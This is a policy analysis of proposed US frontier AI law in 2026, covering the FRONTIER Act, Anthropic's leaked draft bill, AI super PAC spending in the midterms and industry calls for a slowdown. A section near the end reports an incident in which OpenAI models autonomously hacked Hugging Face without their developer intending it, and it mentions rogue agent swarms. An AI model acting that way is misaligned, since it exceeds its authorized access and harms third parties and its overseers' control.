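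The developer can still refuse the fix. It has 14 days to describe what it will do about the evaluator's recommendations, and the evaluator then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The section's fines are for skipping steps like these, not for rejecting the advice. A disagreement between the developer and the evaluator would mostly lead to a written record, though the government could act if the developer broke its own safety framework or its model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

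The fines may not deter the largest companies much either. A "very large" developer is one that, over three years, has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion on AI. A developer at the revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine of $1 million a day would cost it about 22 percent of its revenue. For a company with 20 times that revenue, the fine would be about 1 percent. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which might matter more.

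Because a developer has to meet both the spending and revenue tests, a company could avoid most of the bill by not selling anything. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model, used it only for its own research and had no revenue would have to report critical incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework, an audit or a licensed evaluator. Rep. Jay Obernolte's stated aim, in his office's release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, is to spare smaller innovators by tying coverage to research spending. That explains the spending test, but not why a big spender should also need revenue to be covered.

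The bill also dropped the June draft's protection for employees who report violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill left whistleblowers with no way to report violations. Employees may be the only people who know that a developer has kept something from its evaluator.

### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computation (10^26 operations), revenue and spending, but may not lower them. This could become a large gap in coverage, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The law wouldn't cover it, even though it would be just as dangerous. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider such efficiency gains when setting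 the thresholds, although they are mainly a reason to lower the thresholds.

A developer that expected to become more efficient would like this clause, but there is also a decent argument for it. An agency that can lower its own threshold can extend its authority to companies Congress never meant to regulate, which may be too small to have noticed the bill. Legislators who fear a zealous agency can reasonably let it regulate less than the law permits and keep for themselves the power to regulate more. This is like the capped delegation in Ottaviani's example, but the cap works less well here because it limits which models the agency can regulate, and the right limit is likely to change every year.

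Offering a compromise would be one way to tell a concession from a precaution. For example, Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold for a year while it decides whether to make the change permanent. Legislators who worried only about an agency expanding on its own would have little reason to refuse.

### How the government could stop a model

The emergency power belongs to the Commerce Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. It works in two stages.

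1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there isn't time. The order lasts for up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
2. The Secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order, which lasts for 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

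The steps leave little time to spare. If the developer asks for a hearing on day ten and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue the final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. A developer, or anyone else who wanted the power to be weaker than it looks, might hope that an overworked office would miss the deadline.

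Emergency orders usually expire. For example, a federal judge who issues a restraining order without hearing the other side normally has to limit it to 14 days, because people make mistakes when they act quickly. The Secretary alone can renew a final order when it expires, whereas extending the expiry date in H.R. 9363 requires a vote in Congress.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This burden of proof helps the developer when a model's safety is in doubt, but it is light. In federal contracting, adequate evidence means enough information to support a reasonable belief. An officer picked by the Secretary can also run the hearing. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds, and they can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. A developer that violates an order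 faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

The government would have to believe that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help with a weapon, harmful conduct without human oversight, or a model escaping control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A developer's lawyers would argue that Congress meant imminent harm.

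Such wording could affect the outcome of a dispute like the one over Fable 5. Anthropic argued that cheaper models could find the same software flaws. The FRONTIER Act counts help with a cyber weapon only if it "is not publicly available", which would favor Anthropic. But a separate exclusion for public information covers only information that people can get from a source other than a general AI model, which would favor the government.

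In some ways Anthropic would have been better off under this bill. The government would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, state what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. The government could have restricted Fable 5 only until Anthropic added a better filter, instead of making the company withdraw the model from everyone. But the actual controls lasted 18 days, and a provisional order under the bill could have lasted longer without a judge considering whether the evidence was good enough.

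### Closing the other routes

The bill would make these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials couldn't use another statute for this purpose unless that statute expressly referred to this section of the bill. A developer that faced an unauthorized restriction could sue.

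After June, a developer would want this clause more than any other in the bill. It would replace the executive's power to act quickly under old statutes with one that expires. If the Secretary refused to act, no other official could step in on these grounds. Supporters of strong regulation could also want the clause, because without it an administration could avoid the law's requirements for evidence and hearings by sending another export-control letter, and the new procedure might go unused.

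The clause would not stop every such letter, because whether it applies depends on the reason for the restriction. Commerce's official reason in June was access by foreigners. An official who wanted to avoid the bill could emphasize foreign intelligence services and say as little as possible about catastrophe. The developer could ask a court to examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but that takes time. The clause also covers only frontier models as the bill defines them, so the government could still use older laws against a dangerous model below the 10^26 threshold.

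The clause might cover a request like the one the administration made to OpenAI, because it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. But the remedy is a lawsuit, and a company that has agreed to cooperate with an administration is unlikely to sue it.

### What happens to the state laws

The best evidence about who asked for changes to the federal bill concerns its preemption clause. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling". By July the sponsors had narrowed the clause to the catastrophic risks the bill addresses, leaving states free to legislate on subjects such as child safety and privacy. Trahan's office says this answered the main objection of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that now supports the bill.

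The documented pressure came from campaigners who wanted stronger rules, and they got part of what they asked for. But the June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, while the July bill would do so permanently. Under the June draft, companies would have had to return to Congress before the three years ran out, which would have given supporters of regulation something to bargain with. An ordinary reason to drop the end date is that companies can plan better under one permanent standard, but dropping it is still a valuable concession to them.

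The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A state could argue that obligations already in force aren't new, so courts might have to decide whether California could still enforce SB 53.

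The timing is also a problem. The bill sets no later date for preemption of state laws, so it would presumably begin as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. During that year, a developer might have no legal duty to publish one. One supporter, whom Trahan's office cites in a statement on Capitol Releases, asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements are ready. The change would be easy, and the sponsors would have little reason to resist it if they had overlooked the gap.

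The state laws have also influenced the federal bill's deadline for reporting incidents. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, as California's law does, but the July bill gives them 72 hours, as New York's does.

### Anthropic's draft and Trahan's revision

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web that month, evaluators would not need a license under the bill. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

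Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use a similar standard of danger but involve a judge at different points. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can stop a model first and defend the decision to a judge later. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until the government had persuaded a court. If that took two weeks, a dangerous model would stay in public use for that time, but a harmless one would avoid two weeks offline if the government was wrong or acting out of spite. Anthropic had a selfish reason to want a judge involved, because it had just been through 18 days with a model offline, but plenty of people with no stake in the company would also want one.

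An unlicensed evaluator is harder to defend as fair, because licensing would let the government remove an evaluator that was too close to its clients. But a scheme without licenses could start immediately, while the FRONTIER Act's evaluations could wait indefinitely for an office that has no budget. A developer could prefer Anthropic's version, which doesn't require licenses, either because it wanted quick evaluations or because it wanted lenient ones.

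Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Summaries are a poor guide to structural choices. The summary of the July bill described the Under Secretary as a new officer with important powers but did not mention that the office had no authorized budget. If the revised text still authorizes no budget, the sponsors probably meant to leave it out, since they had four months to add one.

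### How far the bills got

In September, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of proposals to regulate or promote the AI industry (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal would make developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm to users (*TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would require developers to put advanced systems through an Energy Department testing program before release. In December 2024, a group led by Senator Mitt Romney proposed a new Commerce Department office to review the safeguards on the most powerful models.

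Sponsors from both parties have therefore proposed binding powers over AI without waiting for a disaster, and the FRONTIER Act includes one of the strongest, the power to stop a product. The first prediction doesn't explain why sponsors propose such powers, but it concerns the powers agencies end up with, and the federal bills with binding powers have moved slowly.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. It was still in Energy and Commerce in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, had pressed for a committee vote that month. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September,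 Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the bills had reached the House floor.

The advisory bill, H.R. 9363, had cleared the Science Committee in June. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft from June, and Anthropic's bill was still a circulating proposal. The current Congress had about six weeks left when Trahan published her revised summary. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

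## Industry money, divided companies and public opinion in 2026

While the AI bills were pending, people in the AI industry spent heavily on the elections for the next Congress, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. This spending bears on the fourth prediction, that an industry's money will buy less influence as public attention rises. The companies also disagreed openly about regulation, which bears on the third prediction, that regulators can get binding powers without a disaster when an industry is divided or fears something worse.

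### Two networks

Leading the Future, the larger network, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $37.3 million in spending across 50 races. It also says the network copied the design of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, with one arm for each party.

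Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Much of its money comes through a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. The nonprofit said in June it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given it $20 million in February, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026).

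Anthropic barred the use of its gift on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). A gift that pays for a group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns, so the condition matters less than it may seem to. Six people at Anthropic also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from Dario Amodei (Citation Needed, *Public First*). By December 1 the network's Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*) and its Republican arm had spent $7.9 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*).

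### The race against Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, nearly all of what it spent opposing candidates that cycle. Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the tracker.

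Bores lost in June, although the side supporting him in the fight over AI had spent more than the side opposing him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, was expected to win and had $10 million in help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so the side that opposed Bores did not get a candidate with different AI policies.

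Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that this kind of spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that anyone who pushed AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. But the network didn't publicly celebrate the loss. A critic in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took this silence as a sign that the network knew it hadn't caused the loss. A person familiar with the network's strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, according to a news report on the website of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors regulation.

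### November's results

The AI networks then mostly stayed out of close races. By Sledge's count, 5 percent of their spending on candidates had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The largest exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points.

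The networks' records in seven competitive races look like this:

| Race | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South Carolina Senate** | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | | Andrews (D) |
| **Florida 25th** | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| **Montana 1st** | $590,000 for Flint (R) | | Forstag (D) |
| **North Carolina 1st** | $509,000 for Buckhout (R) | | Davis (D) |
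| **Alabama 2nd** | | $960,000 for Marques (R) | Figures (D) |
| **Colorado 8th** | | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
| **Nebraska Senate** | | $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of its four races, and Public First did in two of its four. The candidates' party is a much better guide to the outcome. Democrats won all six races in which they had a candidate, and in Nebraska the Republican's main opponent was an independent.

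A widely quoted total overstates the AI industry's losses because it includes crypto money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto and AI backing had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners, but more than $64 million of the losing money was crypto money spent on a single Ohio Senate race. The AI money in White's list adds up to about $7.6 million on losers and $2.5 million on winners. The AI groups therefore spent a similar share of their money on losers, but a much smaller amount.

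The PACs describe their record more favorably. Fox News reported that Leading the Future claimed victories in spring primaries in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. But it lost at least one Illinois race, where it spent more than $1 million supporting former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. and Public First spent about $1 million opposing him (Fortune, 2026). After November, Fairshake told a crypto newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI groups also spent heavily on safe seats, so their overall win rates would be just as misleading.

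*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though its own candidates had just lost in Florida and Alabama. Even Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of Leading the Future's main donors, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

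### Did attention make money less useful?

The results fit the fourth prediction, but they would probably look much the same if the prediction were false. Democrats won control of Congress, and Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, interprets the vote as a rejection of President Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. Suppose that in such a year a Republican in a close race has a 20 percent chance of winning, and a super PAC's money raises that chance to 25 percent. Across ten races, the money would add half a win on average. Nobody could detect an effect that small in one election, though a donor might still consider it worth the money.

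Leading the Future's behavior is slightly better evidence. It had $34 million in cash in late October and still avoided most close races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become, and in South Carolina the opponent turned the spending into a slogan. But the group may also have preferred primaries because fewer people vote in them and the parties spend less, so a given sum has more effect even if nobody dislikes the donor.

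Electing candidates is also different from influencing what an agency can do. Congressional committees settle questions like who licenses evaluators, and few voters are watching when they do. At that stage, money given to candidates in safe seats may matter more than money given to candidates who lost, because the safe-seat candidates will be in Congress. Researchers could test this by comparing how members with and without AI money vote on amendments to an AI bill, allowing for their earlier views, but there have been too few votes so far.

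### What worried voters

Most Americans have a poor opinion of AI. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 percent thought its risks outweighed its benefits. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that by September more than 75 percent told CNN they had fears or concerns about its growth. But when David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance. It had still risen more than any other issue, and it may rank higher now, because the survey came before the events of the summer.

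Much of the anger is about data centers, jobs and electricity bills. Stan reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building data centers locally, and that voters rejected the centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits this anger with helping Democrats win key races. The issue may therefore have contributed to the Democratic wave as well as being a rival explanation for the results. On data centers, Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on Newsweek's scorecard, which rates members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptics) to 5 (boosters).

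None of this is direct evidence that voters want a regulator for frontier models. People who live near a proposed data center know it could affect them and can attend a meeting, unlike the possible victims of an AI catastrophe. A legislator can also satisfy the neighbors with zoning rules or lower electricity rates. In his victory speech, Lasher promised to protect children, jobs and the environment from AI, and he could keep all three promises without giving anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.

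The anger could still help a frontier bill, since a member who wants to look tough on AI companies may vote for whichever bill reaches the floor. Supporting safety rules may not be a liability, even among Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill and won his race for the state Senate in June. But this is only one state race, and something else may have decided it.

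### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models autonomously hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. The incident killed nobody, but it was a focusing event for a danger previously known mostly from forecasts.

Legislators began citing the hack almost at once. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. Kelley reported that the hack also prompted the containment rules Subramanyam wanted in the FRONTIER Act. In September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on their 2025 testing bill. In their letter, which Solender obtained for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they cited recent hacks by swarms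 of rogue agents and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The hack was easier to use in an argument than a typical near miss because the safeguards had failed. It also gave sponsors a specific gap to address, since most earlier bills focused on disclosure and testing before release. But it left no grieving families, and the direct victim was a company.

The legislators who cited the hack did not get their votes. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess, and Trump wrote that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". This suggests that a focusing event without deaths can quickly change what legislators propose without persuading the people who control the schedule to hold a vote. But it is too soon to be sure, because less than five months have passed since the hack, and Congress passed the drug law the year after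 the elixir deaths. It is also hard to separate the hack's effect from the effect of the public warnings that current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees gave in September.

### A divided industry

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's December report *AI leaders beg*.

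Amodei gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The industry has therefore split before any vote, so the third prediction does not rely on identifying a split after the outcome is known. Some companies also have something worse to fear, after the export controls in June and with stronger state laws on the way. Even technology companies that are not at the frontier may be moving towards support for federal standards. After the election, the tech policy coalition Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for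 new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

California passed SB 53 with Anthropic's endorsement, which supports the prediction, but Congress has not created binding powers. A split among the companies weakens their opposition but leaves the other veto points in place, and in September the obstacles were Johnson and Trump. The prediction is only that binding powers can come under these conditions, so it would take several more failures to count seriously against it. Success in the next Congress would be better evidence for the prediction if the split mattered more than the change of party control, but that will be hard to show because both will have happened.

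### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

Safety advocates had counted Anthropic as an ally, and many were angry when its draft bill leaked in October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would override state laws on frontier AI, only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter.

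The clause on stopping a model drew the most detailed criticism. A court would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the bill didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought it would probably make frontier models harder to restrict than they are under existing law.

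*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Within days its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that Anthropic would revise the language on state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. This supports Culpepper's argument about quiet politics better than anything in the election results, because the draft was lenient while only legislators and their staff had seen it, and the company promised changes once the public could read it. However, this is a single case, and the evidence is a promise to revise the bill rather than an actual revision.

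### Why a company would ask for regulation

In his post calling AI takeover a hoax, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Companies have asked for regulators with binding powers before, as radio stations did in the 1920s, but usually because they expected to benefit. There are three plausible explanations for why the AI companies are asking for regulation.

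They may sincerely think that AI is dangerous. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed SB 53 in 2025, so its interest in regulation began well before the government shut down its models. The leaked draft also has provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research that Hashim considers better than the FRONTIER Act's. Signing an open letter is easy, but many of the employees who signed presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

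Amodei's proposed waiting period may not be much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic is 60 days ahead of an American rival, and both have to wait 90 days after reaching the same level. If Anthropic reaches it on day 0, it resumes on day 90. The rival reaches it on day 60 and resumes on day 150, so Anthropic is still 60 days ahead. Anthropic would lose ground only to companies that the law doesn't cover, such as Chinese ones.

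A wish for predictable rules explains the draft's court procedure well, given what happened to Anthropic's models in June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Even the ban on new standards fits, since a law that officials can't change is easier to plan around.

Self-certified evaluators don't make the rules more predictable, though, and they are the best evidence that Anthropic wanted a weaker regulator. They hardly suggest that it wanted to burden its rivals, because lenient audits would be cheaper for OpenAI and Google too. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". That charge fits the plan better than it fits the draft, because evaluators inside every laboratory would be expensive and Anthropic might already have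 the staff and procedures to work with them. But the main rivals such a law would burden had backed the call for a slowdown two months earlier.

These motives can coexist in one company, perhaps held by different people. OpenAI's president helped fund a network that wants light regulation, while OpenAI's chief executive endorsed a slowdown. Anthropic's next draft should be better evidence of the company's motives than anyone's statements. If the draft keeps the judge but lets Commerce license evaluators, the company probably cares most about preventing arbitrary orders. If it still lets evaluators certify themselves, after so many safety advocates have explained the problem, it will be much harder to believe that the first draft was only careless.
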